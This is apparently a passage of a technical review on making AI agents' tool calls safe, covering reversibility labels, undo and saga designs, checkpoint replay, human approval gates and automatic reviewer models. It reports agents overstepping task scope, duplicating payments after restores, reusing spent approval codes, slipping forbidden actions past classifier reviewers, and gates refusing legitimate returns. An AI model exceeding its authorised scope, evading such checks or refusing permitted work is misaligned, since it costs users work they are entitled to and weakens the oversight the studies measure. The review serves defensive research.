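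The two sets of labels could be compared for 481 tools and differed for 118. The hints gave the higher class in 85 cases and the lower one in 33. In ten of those 33, the server had marked the tool as read-only while the registry classed it as irreversible. If approval were required from R2 upwards, the choice of labels would change the outcome for 61 tools. Of these, 20 would need approval only under the registry's labels and 41 only under the hints. These counts cannot show which set of labels is right.

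A review of 150 tools suggests that the draft labels are unsettled. Sufi, a coauthor, reviewed the tools and left two unrated for lack of evidence. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. Sufi approved 139 of these ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them, so the result is not an independent measure of agreement.

Most of the disagreement was in the middle classes. The review confirmed the ratings of 58 of the 68 tools that the registry had put in R0 or R4, but only 17 of the 80 rated tools in R1, R2 and R3. It kept one of the 31 R1 tools in that class and moved the other 30 up. Some differences came from assumptions about who can carry out a recovery and whether outsiders might see the change. Others were mistakes, such as a proposed rating of R0 for a browser search tool because the AI system had missed an option that writes the output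 to a file.

### Replaying 2,158 agent runs

Waghmare and Sufi tested the classes on recorded runs to find where each approval rule would have paused the agent. They used 1,046 runs from AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden instructions, and 1,112 from τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations. An attack had succeeded in 47 runs, and they could identify the call responsible in 29 of these.

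| Approval rule | Attack calls paused, out of 29 | Approval points in 1,209 benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about severe actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web visits treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard combines the five classes with the stricter rule for sending data out after a read. The last row shows that its entire advantage over asking about every write came from web visits, which can leak data through the requested address.

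The guard added only nine approval points overall, but in the simulated Slack workspace, where all 11 extra attack calls occurred, approval points in benign runs rose from 34 to 47. In the airline, retail and telecom conversations, the guard required approval as often as the simple write rule did. A support agent that never visits web pages may therefore gain little from the guard.

All the runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, so newer models may make different calls. The replay also never actually paused an agent, so it cannot show whether a person would have refused the 29 calls or what the agent would have tried next.

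Saving prior state made almost no difference to the number of questions. Only 15 of 59 recorded additions to files met the conditions for R1, and 14 of those were in runs with an attack. The other was in a benign run, so backups would have spared honest users only one question.

### Testing the undo

A label such as R1 is a prediction that some undo will work. Waghmare and Sufi tested a number of these predictions on files, on the version-control system Git, on the database SQLite and in three browsers. Many of the undos worked in the simplest case and failed when something else was going on:

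| Action and its undo | Simplest case | Complication | Result with the complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file, then restore a saved copy | The original text returns | A colleague edits another paragraph in between | The colleague's edit is lost |
| Commit to Git, then step back one commit | The repository returns to its earlier state | A merge was in progress | The files return, but Git loses the record of the unfinished merge |
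| Commit to Git, then step back one commit | As above | A colleague commits in between | The undo removes the colleague's commit from the branch and keeps the agent's |
| Create a database table, then delete it | The earlier state returns | A colleague adds a row in between | The row is lost |
| Close a browser tab with unsaved text, then reopen it | The text returns in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari | The page uses a rich-text editor | The text is lost in all three |

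The registry put Git commits in R1, but the unfinished merge shows that this label needs a condition. It put creating a table in R2 because deleting the table can leave traces, and SQLite did keep an empty internal table after deleting one that numbered its rows automatically.

More careful undos protected the colleague's work. A three-way merge compares the original file, the agent's version and the current version, then removes only the agent's changes. It undid the agent's edit when the colleague had edited a different paragraph, and left the file unchanged when the colleague and the agent had edited the same line. For a database row, the undo restored the old value only if the row still contained what the agent had written.

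That database tool was in R4 because each update becomes permanent before the call returns, so a later rollback has nothing to cancel. The careful undo still restored the row because the old values had been saved. A cautious label can therefore be correct for the tool as shipped but too strict for a team that saves the old values.

The browser results show how much a label can depend on details outside the tool. When a page saved every keystroke in the browser's local storage, reopening the tab restored the full text in all three browsers. The browsers ran under different conditions, so the results can't be used to rank them. All of these tests used a few local examples chosen to check particular claims, and the colleague's changes never arrived during the undo. The tests can therefore disprove a label, but they can't be used to estimate how often undos fail in practice.

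### What labels are good for

People and models agree fairly well on whether a tool is destructive. In Yao and colleagues' study, two models' judgments agreed with a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human annotators, who settled their answers together, agreed with the models' final labels on 51 of the 56 tools they were sure about. In the other five cases, the models labelled an action destructive that the humans considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

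Together with the pattern in Sufi's review, this suggests using labels mainly for the two ends of the scale. A label from a trusted source can identify calls that only read and calls, such as `send_email`, that nobody can undo. For calls in between, testing the undo is more useful than choosing the right class. Before the shop lets its agent change addresses freely, a developer should change the address on an order, have a colleague edit the same order, run the undo and check what the order then contains.

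If the harness tracks what the agent has already read, it can also use labels in rules that cover the whole session. The shop could label `get_order` and `run_sql` as sources of private data and `send_email` as a tool that can send data out, then hold any email to a new recipient after a lookup. Imperfect labels can still help, because the server's own access checks limit which orders the agent can read.

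## Undoing what an agent has done

The harness can undo a call by, for example, restoring a saved copy of the old data, cancelling a message that has not been sent yet, or taking a second action that offsets the first. It usually has to prepare for this before the call, because the old value may be gone afterwards.

Researchers have paid less attention to undoing agents' actions than to agents' memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) coded 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and found more work on storing and retrieving that information than on governing or recovering it. It calls rollback "the rarest capability". The paper describes its collection as a map of the research, not a census, so the finding does not show how many commercial products have an undo button. Companies clearly do need to undo agents' actions. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li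 and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of companies in which 79% of respondents had reversed one.

### Keeping the old data

A snapshot is a copy of data at one moment, and a version-control system such as Git stores a series of them. The harness in *L3M* (2026) saves a file's old contents to Git before each write, then groups the copies from each agent turn into a single commit.

Snapshots work only if they cover what the agent changes. Hermes, one of the agents Wu and colleagues studied, copies a project's files before the agent writes to them or runs a terminal command that Hermes recognises as destructive. It keeps at most 20 snapshots per project by default and skips files larger than 10 megabytes. Hermes therefore has no copy of a large database file, or of anything deleted by a command it doesn't recognise as destructive.

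Restoring a snapshot can also undo changes that should be kept. If the agent sets a wrong address at noon and the shop restores last night's snapshot of the database, the old address comes back, but every order from that morning disappears. The tests on Git and SQLite in the previous section showed the same kind of loss on a smaller scale. Snapshots suit data that only the agent edits, such as a draft product description.

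Soft deletion hides a record or moves it elsewhere instead of erasing it. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early design for running agents' actions with an undo, suggests copying an email before deleting it. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a system that repairs cloud services, replaces file deletion with a move to a backup volume. Soft deletion protects only against deletions made through the modified tool. If the shop's agent has a safe `delete_note` tool but can also run `DELETE` through `run_sql`, it can still erase the notes. The software must also keep the deleted record until someone notices the mistake, which conflicts with a customer's request to have their data erased.

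Database transactions give a stronger guarantee. A transaction groups several changes so that the database keeps either all of them or none. Until the program commits the transaction, a rollback removes every change in it. GoEx can hold a transaction open until the user has checked the result, but this reduces performance. If a customer takes an hour to confirm a new address, a clerk who needs to edit the same order may have to wait that long.

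A transaction also covers only its own database. If the shop's server records a refund, tells the bank to pay it and then rolls back, the record disappears but the customer keeps the money. The rollback leaves the shop worse off, because it no longer knows that it paid.

### Holding an effect back

Staging keeps an action from taking effect until the harness or a person releases it. The agent can save an email as a draft, which the shop can delete before anyone outside reads it. With delayed sending, the mail server holds the email for perhaps ten minutes, and the shop can cancel it only if someone notices the mistake in that time.

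In a dry run, a service reports what a call would do without doing it. Chen and colleagues instruct the agent in STRATUS to use a dry-run option wherever Kubernetes, a widely used system for running cloud software, provides one. The result can be out of date by the time the agent makes the real call.

Staging works only if the agent can continue without the real result. It usually can with an email, because the harness can tell the model that the message is waiting. A payment is harder to stage if the next step needs the bank's confirmation number, which does not exist until the money moves.

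### The saga, step by step

When a task involves several outside systems, no single transaction can cover it. Garcia-Molina and Salem's saga pattern splits such a task into steps, T1 to Tn, that each take effect immediately. Every step has a compensating step, C1 to Cn. If a step fails, the program compensates for the completed ones, starting with the latest:

```
Success:            T1, T2, …, Tn
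Failure at step j:  T1, …, T(j−1), then C(j−1), …, C1
```

Suppose a customer has ordered two lamps at 39 euros each. Before the parcel leaves, the customer asks the shop to cancel one lamp and send the other to a neighbour. The agent makes four calls:

| Step | Call | Compensating step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `issue_refund` pays back 39 euros | Cancel the refund, or ask the customer to pay again |
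| 2 | `set_delivery_address` enters the neighbour's address | Restore the old address, which the harness saved |
| 3 | `send_email` confirms both changes | Send a correction |
| 4 | `run_sql` removes one lamp from the packing list | None, because the call fails |

The fourth call fails because the warehouse has already packed both lamps and labelled them for the customer's own address. The saga runs C3, which emails a correction, then C2, which restores the address so that the record matches the parcel, and then C1, which cancels the refund because the customer is getting both lamps.

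Programs compensate in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) gives the example of a trip whose hotel dates depend on the flight. For the shop, strict reverse order is a problem because the correction, which tells the customer that the shop has cancelled the refund, would go out before C1 has tried to cancel it. It would be better to restore the address and cancel the refund first, then write the correction from the results of those two steps.

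The first email stays in the customer's inbox even after a perfect correction. The customer may have read it, asked the neighbour to stay at home and spent the 39 euros. Other people can also act on a half-finished saga. If a clerk prints a new label while the order shows the neighbour's address, restoring the database will not change the label. A database transaction would have hidden the new address from the clerk until the commit. Chang and Geng accept losing this protection so that steps can run over a long time.

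The agent could have avoided most of this by changing the order of the calls. The packing list was the step most likely to fail, so it should have come first, and the email should have come last. The failure would then have left nothing to compensate for.

When a user changes their plans, the agent may need to undo only part of the task. If the customer changes their mind about the neighbour but still wants to cancel the lamp, the refund can stand. Zhai and colleagues propose finding the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the user's new wishes, undoing the work from that point and keeping everything before it. In their tests with simulated tools, the results were about as good as after a complete restart, which threw away 14.6 times as many finished steps.

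### When a compensating step fails

Suppose the address is back to normal, but the bank rejects the cancellation because the refund has already settled. The saga is now stuck, because the shop can neither finish the original plan, since both lamps are in the parcel, nor return to the starting point.

If the bank is only temporarily unavailable, the harness can retry the cancellation, using an idempotency key in case the first attempt went through. It should record each completed compensation so that if it crashes halfway, it can continue from there instead of emailing the customer a second correction. If the bank's refusal is final, a person has to choose between asking the customer for 39 euros and accepting the loss.

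A log entry that recorded only that the saga "rolled back" would hide any effects that were not undone. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), a system for running agents' tool calls as transactions, labels the result of each effect separately. An effect is "clean" if its compensation worked, "leaked" if an irreversible action had already gone out, and "unresolved" if the compensation failed or nobody had written one. The system reports leaked and unresolved effects to an operator. In the shop's case, the address would be clean, the email leaked and the refund unresolved.

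### Where the undo step comes from

A saga works only if someone has written a correct compensating step for each action. In GoEx, a language model can write the undo along with the action. The system stores each pair in a table and records whether the undo worked, so that it can avoid a bad one next time. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model "to be wrong at most once". One wrong undo may be acceptable for a file, but it could be expensive for a payment. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to those actions.

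GoEx can also test a proposed undo before the real action. For a database, the model generates a small mock database with the same structure, and the system runs the action and its undo there. The test can miss anything the model left out of the mock database, such as a rule that emails the customer when an order changes. GoEx connects to real services such as Slack, but Patil and colleagues don't report how often an undo worked.

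*CoAgent* (2026) builds undo into its tools. A `prepare` part saves what the undo will need, an `exec` part acts, and a `reverse` part restores the old state. Before `exec` deletes a database, for example, `prepare` copies its structure and rows. Tools that send external mail or make payments have no `reverse` part, so the system holds their calls until agents earlier in the order have finished.

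SagaLLM applies the saga to groups of agents. Its design pairs each flight, hotel or train booking with a cancellation and stores the inputs, results and dependencies that the cancellation needs. The experiments used four planning problems and did not make or cancel any bookings. One problem was to plan a family dinner for which one guest's flight lands three hours late. Claude 3.7 on its own produced a new plan that left a turkey in the oven with nobody at home. SagaLLM stores constraints, such as needing someone at home while the oven is on, outside the conversation and has separate agents check the plan against them. The tests therefore support independent checks on plans, but provide little evidence about undoing real actions.

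Kang and colleagues tested a simplified saga-style safeguard on six models in simulated customer service. It raised the average task score for four models in airline conversations but lowered it for five in retail conversations.

STRATUS has the strongest evidence that undo helps an agent do its job. One of its agents tries to repair a failing cloud service, and a separate undo agent reverses the attempt if it makes things worse. Before each attempt, the system records the current state. It then runs at most 20 commands and compares the severity of the problem before and after:

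```
severity = w1 · alerts + w2 · broken service agreements + w3 · unhealthy machines
```

If the severity has not risen, the change stays. Otherwise the undo agent works backwards through a stack of recorded actions. In one of the paper's examples, a bad software image raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

Chen and colleagues prove that the severity after each attempt never exceeds its starting value if only one agent writes at a time and every undo restores the old state exactly. The guarantee does not cover the time during an attempt, so users of the service could still get errors while the severity was at 30, even though the failed attempt leaves no trace in the formal account.

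Using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents on two benchmarks of cloud failures. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this to the ability to undo and try again. The setting suits undo unusually well because Kubernetes stores a description of the desired state and adjusts the running system to match it. The results also come from test environments, and *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, lists STRATUS separately from four systems that their operators report using in production.

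### Runtimes that wait before acting

Newer systems combine compensation with staging. Atomix sorts actions by whether the harness can undo or delay them. It carries out reversible actions at once and compensates for them if the task fails. It holds irreversible ones, such as emails, until the task is complete and no earlier work on the same data is pending. Meanwhile, the agent gets a reply that the email is queued. In the lamp example, the agent would restore the address and try to cancel the refund, and the confirmation would never be sent.

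Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with a working mail and web endpoint that kept every message it received. They made tasks fail in five ways, including tool errors and timeouts, and counted the emails that went out even though the task had failed:

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and running the steps again | 200 |
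| Atomix, with email wrongly classified | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails it should have sent, so Atomix did not get its result by blocking everything. Two other methods that hold emails back also sent none wrongly, but they needed more code for each tool. In the fourth row, a single error in the labels discussed in the previous section removed most of the protection.

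In a second test, Mohammadi and colleagues ran 30 simulated retail tasks with GPT-4.1 and gave each tool call a 30% chance of a fault. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving stray or duplicated effects, while the saga and most other methods completed 7% or less. Restoring a checkpoint did about as well, at 53%, so the advantage of Atomix over checkpoints lies mainly in handling actions that cannot be undone.

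Atomix cannot guarantee that two irreversible actions either both happen or both fail. If it releases a bank transfer and the mail server then fails permanently, the transfer has gone through but the email can't be sent. Only the outside services could prevent this, by offering a way to prepare both actions and then confirm them together, but most do not.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also delays outgoing actions, but checks the whole task before releasing anything. The system makes local changes in a separate copy, puts messages in an outbox, and tracks which results the agent used to produce each change or message. In the paper's main example, an agent investigates a fault by reading logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each call looks reasonable on its own, but the message may reveal the key.

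Cordon stopped all 45 risky tasks in its evaluation before they took effect, while versions of existing defences stopped 14. These figures measure prevention, since the system caught the problem while the message was still in the outbox. Chen and colleagues tested rollback in five scripted runs. Restoring local state took about 4 milliseconds, and the agent passed all 15 checks of whether it could resume.

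### Restoring the agent does not restore the world

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints of the agent's conversation and progress, so that a long task can continue after a crash. The name suggests a saved game, where loading an old save resets everything. For an agent, it resets only the agent:

1. The harness saves a checkpoint after the shop approves a refund.
2. The agent refunds 39 euros.
3. Another tool crashes before the next checkpoint.
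4. The harness restores the checkpoint, in which the refund is approved but not yet paid.
5. The agent refunds another 39 euros.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues tested this with bank transfers in *ACRFence* (2026). Their simulated bank rejected any transfer that reused a reference number, which would have stopped an ordinary program that sent the same request again. But the agent, Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B, wrote a new reference number after each restore. It paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore, and never without one.

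A restored agent can also get back an approval that it has already used. Suppose a manager gives the agent a single-use code to delete one customer's data. The agent uses it, and an employee then rewinds the agent to the moment before the deletion. The code is in the agent's context again, and the employee can have the agent use it to delete another customer's data. In the experiment, a server that checked only whether a code was genuine accepted both attempts at reuse, while a server that kept a list of used codes refused them.

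Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated or leftover effects in all 12 frameworks they surveyed, and none guaranteed that a tool call would run exactly once. They propose keeping a log of irreversible calls outside the checkpoint. After the agent was restored from a checkpoint, a small language model would compare each new call with the log. If the call had the same purpose as a logged one, the agent would get the old result and the call would not run again. If the recipient or another important detail had changed, the system would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task.

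This system is still a proposal, and the comparing model could make mistakes. For example, it might treat a refund for a second, identical lamp as a repeat of the first refund. According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), another system, Crab, already returns stored responses to a restored agent so that the agent does not repeat completed actions.

Saving checkpoints more often would narrow the gap but not close it. A crash between paying and saving leads to a second payment if the harness pays first, and leaves the customer without the money if it saves "paid" first. Wu and colleagues tried both orders on 96 tasks involving payments, messages and changes to outside resources, with a fault between the two steps. Recovery went wrong in 90 cases when the action came first and in 93 when the save came first. The harness and the service need a shared record, such as an idempotency key that the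 service stores with the payment.

Wu and colleagues also restored checkpoints in 1,735 runs across five systems. In 67% of the runs, the checkpoint omitted some of the agent's own state that later steps relied on. For example, a system might restore old files but keep a newer note saying that the tests had passed, even though they had passed on a different version of the files. E2B avoided these mismatches by saving a virtual machine's files and memory together, but its snapshots could not include external systems such as a bank or mail server.

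Only 2.3% of those runs lost track of an outside effect, mainly because few of the benchmark tasks involved such effects. A developer who tests recovery on these tasks could easily miss the double refund. *UndoBench* (2026) addresses this by scoring recovery separately from the ability to complete a task, and reports severe duplication when a service's confirmation gets lost.

### Can undo replace checks before a call?

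Patil and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the action in advance. They give the example of a cake, which is better judged by tasting it than by checking the recipe, but concede that the process may matter more for an audit report. If the user can undo an action, or knows that the damage is limited, the agent can act first and the user can check afterwards.

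This is convincing for some of the shop's work. An employee can quickly tell whether a rewritten product description is good, but would find the SQL statement that changes it much harder to read. If the new text is still a draft, discarding it does no harm. STRATUS shows a further benefit, which is that an agent can try more than one solution if it can fail safely.

STRATUS can undo a bad repair because an increase in alerts reveals the problem within 20 commands. A refund to the wrong customer doesn't set off an alert, so a shop may not notice it until the recovery window has closed.

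The delay also gives other people time to build on the mistake. STRATUS avoids this by locking out other agents during a repair, but a shop cannot lock its orders for weeks. A version check can stop the undo from overwriting newer work, but then someone has to resolve the conflict by hand.

Undoing an action also cannot retrieve information that has reached the wrong person. In the GoEx paper, Patil and colleagues suggest that users who worry about wrong emails let the agent read mail but not send it. This restriction applies before the call, so it does not rely on undo.

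## When to run a call, ask a person or refuse

Some refunds and emails can't be undone, so the harness needs an approval gate, which checks each call and then runs it, holds it for a person to approve, or refuses it. Holding every call would stop most mistakes only if people read every approval request carefully, and many don't.

### Weighing the cost of asking against the loss it prevents

Whether a question is worth asking depends on five quantities:

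- `p`: the chance that the call is wrong
- `L`: the loss if it is wrong and nobody corrects it
- `r`: the share of that loss that remains after recovery
- `q`: the chance that a reviewer catches the error
- `c`: the cost of asking, including the reviewer's time and the delay

If the harness runs the call without asking, the expected loss is `p · r · L`. If it asks, the reviewer removes a share `q` of that loss, but the shop pays `c`. Asking therefore pays when:

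```
q · p · r · L > c
```

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides rough values for `q` and `c`. In the study, 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. With the best of four prompt designs, they caught 76% of the unsafe requests and took a median of 33 seconds per decision. If an employee costs the shop 30 euros an hour, 33 seconds cost about 28 cents. The other values below are invented, and `p` is 1% throughout.

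| Call | `L` | `r` | Loss prevented by asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `set_delivery_address` in the morning, old address saved | €80 | 0.05 | €0.03 | Run |
| The same call just before the van leaves | €80 | 1 | €0.61 | Ask |
| `issue_refund` for one lamp | €39 | 0.8 | €0.24 | Run |
| `issue_refund` for ten lamps | €390 | 0.8 | €2.37 | Ask |
| `send_email` to confirm a change to the customer | €2 | 1 | €0.02 | Run |
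| `send_email` with order details to a new recipient | €500 | 1 | €3.80 | Ask |

The agent needs to ask a person before changing the address only when nobody would have time to correct a mistake. It can send the confirmation email without asking, even though sending is irreversible, because a mistake in the email would do little harm.

For refunds, the break-even amount is about 46 euros. A fixed threshold like this encourages people to split a large refund into small ones. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports simulated attacks in which splitting a payment always worked when the policy had no limit on the total and never worked when it had one.

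The harness can also adjust `p` for each call. If the order number in a refund call appears nowhere in the customer's messages, `p` might be 20%, and asking about a 39-euro refund would prevent an expected loss of 4.74 euros. The value of `q` depends on who answers. A customer can say which lamp is broken, but a dishonest one won't object to a refund that is too high.

The formula leaves out the cost of refusing legitimate calls. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study refused 14% of legitimate calls with the best prompt. If each refusal costs the shop one euro, a question costs about 42 cents instead of 28, which changes none of the decisions in the table. Reviewers in a real shop would see far fewer bad calls than the volunteers, so they would probably refuse a smaller share of the good ones but also miss a larger share of the bad ones.

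Sometimes asking a person still leaves too much risk. Suppose the agent proposes to delete old orders through `run_sql`, which would save the shop 50 euros if correct. The shop has no backup, and there is a 50% chance that the call would delete orders it needs, at a loss of 20,000 euros. Even with a reviewer who catches 76% of such errors, the expected loss is 2,400 euros, so the harness should refuse without asking.

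The harness should also refuse any call that the customer has no right to make, however small the loss or easy the undo.

### Approval fatigue

People tend to read permission prompts less carefully as they see more of them. Users of the coding agent Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were correct. Better evidence comes from asking people how they read prompts, or from giving them bad requests and counting how many they approve.

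In a survey of 16 users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to make prompts go away. Hossain and colleagues showed volunteers a conventional prompt with a short description of the action, and the volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that players of a browser game about approving agents' commands missed about one threat in three over 40,000 plays, though people may be less careful in a game than at work.

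In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn developers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because a tired user may approve the same request ten times without wanting the action. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Most of the actions that went beyond the agent's task had explicit human approval.

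The rule gives different answers as `q` falls. The values of `q` here are invented, and `c` stays at 28 cents:

| Prompts per day | `q` | Smallest refund worth a question |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76% | €46 |
| 50 | 38% | €92 |
| 200 | 10% | €350 |

In practice `c` would fall too, because a tired reviewer clicks faster. If each decision takes two seconds, asking costs less than 2 cents, and under the formula it is worth asking about a 39-euro refund even when `q` is 10%. Applied to one call at a time, the formula can therefore justify almost any prompt, because it leaves out how each prompt reduces the attention left for the others.

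The shop should instead compare whole policies. Suppose it makes 200 refunds of 39 euros and ten of 390 euros every day. Asking about only the ten large ones, with `q` at 76%, prevents an expected loss of about 24 euros a day. Asking about all 210, with `q` at 10%, prevents about 9 euros. *Approve What, Exactly?* reaches a similar conclusion using an assumed model of fatigue, in which fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

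### Checking only the calls that change something

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Humans appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

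Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where developers can often undo changes through version control. When a shop's support agent looks up an order, issues a refund and sends an email, two of its three calls are hard to undo, so the 0.8% figure is a poor guide to how often such an agent makes calls of that kind.

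In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors in mutating calls matter more than errors in calls that only read. They compared each run on τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with a successful run of the same task. They counted how much the two runs differed in the number of mutating steps and in the number of other steps, then estimated how each difference affected the odds of success.

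| Reduction in the odds of success per extra difference | Mutating steps | Other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Airline tasks | 87–96% | 4–19% |
| Retail tasks | 55–92% | 1–9% |

The ranges cover GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen3 model. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, its odds of success are 4 to 1. Cutting those odds by 96% lowers its success rate to about 14%, while cutting them by 19% lowers it only to 76%.

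Part of this result follows from the benchmark's scoring, which compares the final database with the expected one. An extra lookup leaves the database unchanged, while an extra cancellation nearly always makes it wrong. The analysis also counts steps without checking their arguments, so it misses a refund to the wrong order when the total number of refunds is correct. Even so, the benchmark measures what matters to the shop, which is what happens to its orders and money.

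Mutating steps made up only 14–18% of all steps, so Cuadron and colleagues built a safeguard that intervenes at those steps. Before each one, a second model describes the call in plain language and asks the user to confirm it. The safeguard also reminds the agent of the relevant rules and removes old material from its context. Success rates rose in ten of twelve comparisons on customer-service tasks, by as much as 19.7 percentage points, and fell slightly in the other two.

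Tests with Qwen3 on corrected versions of the tasks show how much each part contributed:

| Safeguard | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 66.9% |
| Reminder of the rules | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Confirmation by the user | 68.7% | 80.5% |
| Both | 78.7% | 77.7% |

A reminder, which takes none of the user's time, helped about as much as a confirmation. Claude Sonnet 4 simulated the confirming users, and it doesn't get tired or click through prompts to finish sooner. The results support concentrating checks on mutating calls, but probably overstate how much real users' confirmations would help.

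### Refusing calls that cannot be undone

POLAR, the gate built by Kang and colleagues, refuses calls according to how well they can be undone. A person first classifies how each mutating tool in a domain can be reversed, using five tiers. The weight `w`, from 0 to 1, is that person's confidence in the entry.

| Tier | How the call can be undone | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool reverses it exactly | `w` | Putting an order on hold, if another tool releases it |
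| T2 | It can be reversed while a condition holds | `w` if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | `set_delivery_address` before dispatch |
| T3 | Another tool offsets it at a known loss | `w × (1 − loss)` | A refund that the shop can cancel for a fee |
| T4 | It uses up something irreplaceable | 0 | Redeeming a single-use voucher |
| T5 | Its effect reaches someone outside | 0 | `send_email` |

When the agent proposes a call, the program scores the sequence of undo steps by its weakest step. It refuses the call if the score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence. For example, with a weight of 0.95, a refund that costs 10% to cancel scores 0.855 and can run. If cancelling costs 20%, the refund scores 0.76 and the program refuses it. The program doesn't run the undo steps, so a mistake in the written entries can let through a call that nobody can reverse.

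Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, attempting 150 runs for each combination. The table gives the change in mean task reward, a score from 0 to 1, compared with the same model without the gate.

| Tasks | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Nemotron Nano 9B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
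| Airline | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.11 | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Retail | −0.10 | +0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Telecom | +0.04 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.06 |

Mean reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations. The four models that did worst on airline tasks without the gate all improved on them, which accounts for half of these gains. The two stronger models had lower mean reward with the gate on both airline and retail tasks.

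Of 1,745 refused calls, the program blocked 52% because it found no way to undo them, and nearly all the others because their effects would reach someone outside. In retail, it mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers often have good reason to request. These refusals suggest that blocking can help a weak agent because it makes so many wrong calls, but stops more correct calls when the agent is strong.

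It is also unclear whether the tiers themselves helped, because refusing almost every change worked about as well for this weak model. In a separate test on airline tasks, Kang and colleagues allowed only T1 entries. The airline tools have none, so the program refused almost every change. Reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 when the program used all the reversible and compensable tiers.

Task reward measures whether the agent completed the task, not how much harm the gate prevented. Nobody labelled the refused calls as harmful or harmless, so a useful refusal and an unnecessary one look the same in the data.

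The decision rule suggests another weakness in POLAR, which estimates something close to `r` but ignores the chance of an error and the size of the loss. It would block a harmless confirmation email and allow a reversible change to a stranger's order. The software can ask the user for consent instead of refusing, which would suit retail better, but Kang and colleagues have no reliable results for that option.

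### Automatic approval

Coding agents increasingly use a second model to review tool calls. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan now start in a mode that does this, called "auto mode". Anthropic's classifier, as first described, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because these might persuade it to approve a bad call. A quick first check passes most actions, and a slower one examines the rest. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops and asks a person.

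In Anthropic's own tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed about nine of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far (17%), but the sample is small, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history.

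The code editor Cursor has a similar feature. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that the feature blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Neither figure measures how many harmful actions get through.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, using tasks whose instructions deliberately left out part of what the user wanted. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't mention that colleagues' files must stay.

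| Automatic reviewer | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| Codex | 93% | 10% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |

These rates are much worse than Anthropic's, partly because the reviewers lacked the rules they needed. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result. Stronger reviewing models did not reliably help. Claude Opus 5.5 approved just one of 24 forbidden actions, but the number was that low only because the model refused to answer in the second stage of the check, and Claude Code treats a refusal there as a block.

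Adding one sentence about the permitted scope helped much more. When Yang and colleagues repeated the decisions on the same actions, the reviewers approved 67% to 92% of forbidden actions without the sentence and 8% to 26% with it. They also blocked fewer permitted actions when they had the sentence. When the agents received it, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 new runs. The sentences came from the benchmark's answers and were complete, but a real user's instructions may not be.

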